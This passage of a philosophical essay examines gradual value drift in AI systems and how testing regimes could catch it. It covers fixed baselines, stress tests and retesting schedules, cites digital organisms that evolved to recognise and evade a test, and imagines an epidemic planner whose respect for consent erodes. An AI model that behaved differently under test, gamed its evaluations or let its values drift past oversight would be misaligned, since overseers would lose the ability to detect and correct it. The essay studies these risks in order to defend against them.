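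Carlsmith explains why good behaviour before release is limited evidence of how a system will behave later, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Testers can't try every situation it will meet, the world changes, and the system may acquire new knowledge and abilities. A test supports a claim about the system at the time it was tested, so a claim about its values five years after release needs a new test then.

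Whether testing catches a gradual decline also depends on which version the developers use for comparison. Suppose an AI system gives acceptable answers to 90 per cent of questions about consent, and each new version does 1.5 percentage points worse than the last. If the developers approve any version that scores within 2 points of its predecessor, they will approve every one, and after 20 versions the score will be 60 per cent. If they instead require each version to score within 5 points of the original, they will reject the fourth new version, which scores 6 points lower.

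Comparison with the original also makes drift easier to distinguish from chance. With 400 questions per test, two scores of about 90 per cent typically differ by about 2 points through chance alone. Chance could therefore easily explain a fall of 1.5 points between two versions, but not a fall of 15 points over ten versions.

Repeated testing can also go wrong. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

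None of these organisms intended to cheat. If developers keep whichever versions do best on a fixed list of questions, they too may end up with systems that are good at those questions and not much else. They can reduce this danger by storing the original system and testing both it and the current one on new questions, so that the reference stays the same when the questions change. They could also reserve some tests for deciding whether to stop the whole series, and not use them to choose between versions.

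Vredenburgh's discussion of banks suggests another kind of test. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied more on *stress tests*, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Testers could similarly ask the epidemic planner how many deaths a consultation would have to cause for the planner to cancel it. If it honestly answered 10,000 in the first year and 500 in the tenth, its respect for consent has probably weakened, even if it has held every consultation so far.

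Without such tests, people might have to wait for an accident to reveal the problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing for accumulative risks, because a society may absorb every shock until it is too weak to survive one. A drifting agent may also cause no accidents before the catastrophe. Vredenburgh also objects morally to regulators deliberately keeping safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will change public opinion, because that treats the victims merely as a means.

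Kasirzadeh classes the safety frameworks of leading AI developers as a kind of *enterprise risk management*, in which companies organise their own assessments, typically in a continuing cycle. Repetition is necessary for catching gradual corruption, but a company could test its system every six months and still compare each version only with the previous one. An adequate framework would require developers to do four things:

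- Test the system again on fixed dates and after a set number of updates, even if it has not become more capable.
- Compare each version with the one they first approved.
- Test everything that affects the system's behaviour, including its memory, its tools and any instructions it has written for itself.
- Restore an earlier version, or take away some of the system's powers, if the difference exceeds a limit they chose in advance.

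If new tests were required only when a system became more capable, a system whose values changed while its abilities stayed the same would not be retested.

### Whether a drifted agent is simply a misaligned one

A critic might say that none of this describes a new kind of risk. The epidemic planner ends up as a powerful AI system with bad values, which is what people have worried about all along, and on this view it matters little how it got those values.

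The critic is right that once the planner has decided to release the vaccine, it makes little difference to the victims whether it was always going to do so. But how it came to that decision matters to anyone who wants to prevent it. Similarly, regular inspection could have prevented the collapse of a bridge that had rusted for forty years, but only better design would have prevented a collapse caused by an engineer's mistake.

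Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has sound values when its developers release it, and a 2 per cent chance each year that a sound system loses them for good. The chance that its values are still sound after fifteen years is 0.9 × 0.98¹⁵, or about 66 per cent. If the developers could guarantee sound values at release, this would rise to 74 per cent. If they instead halved the yearly risk, it would rise to 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a developer who thought only about the day of release would never consider reducing the yearly risk.

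The critic could fall back on Carlsmith's definition and say that a system whose experiences will corrupt it was misaligned from the start. That is a reasonable use of "misaligned", but it changes what alignment requires. Developers would have to show both what the system's aims are now and how those aims will respond to years of experience that no developer can foresee.

In some cases of gradual corruption, the AI system never becomes misaligned. The health ministers, for example, slowly become corrupt while their planner keeps doing exactly what they want. Carlsmith recognises that designers may have bad intentions, and treats this as part of the broader problem of making AI go well. To catch such a case, someone would have to compare the ministers' instructions with those they gave in the first year, and be in a position to object.
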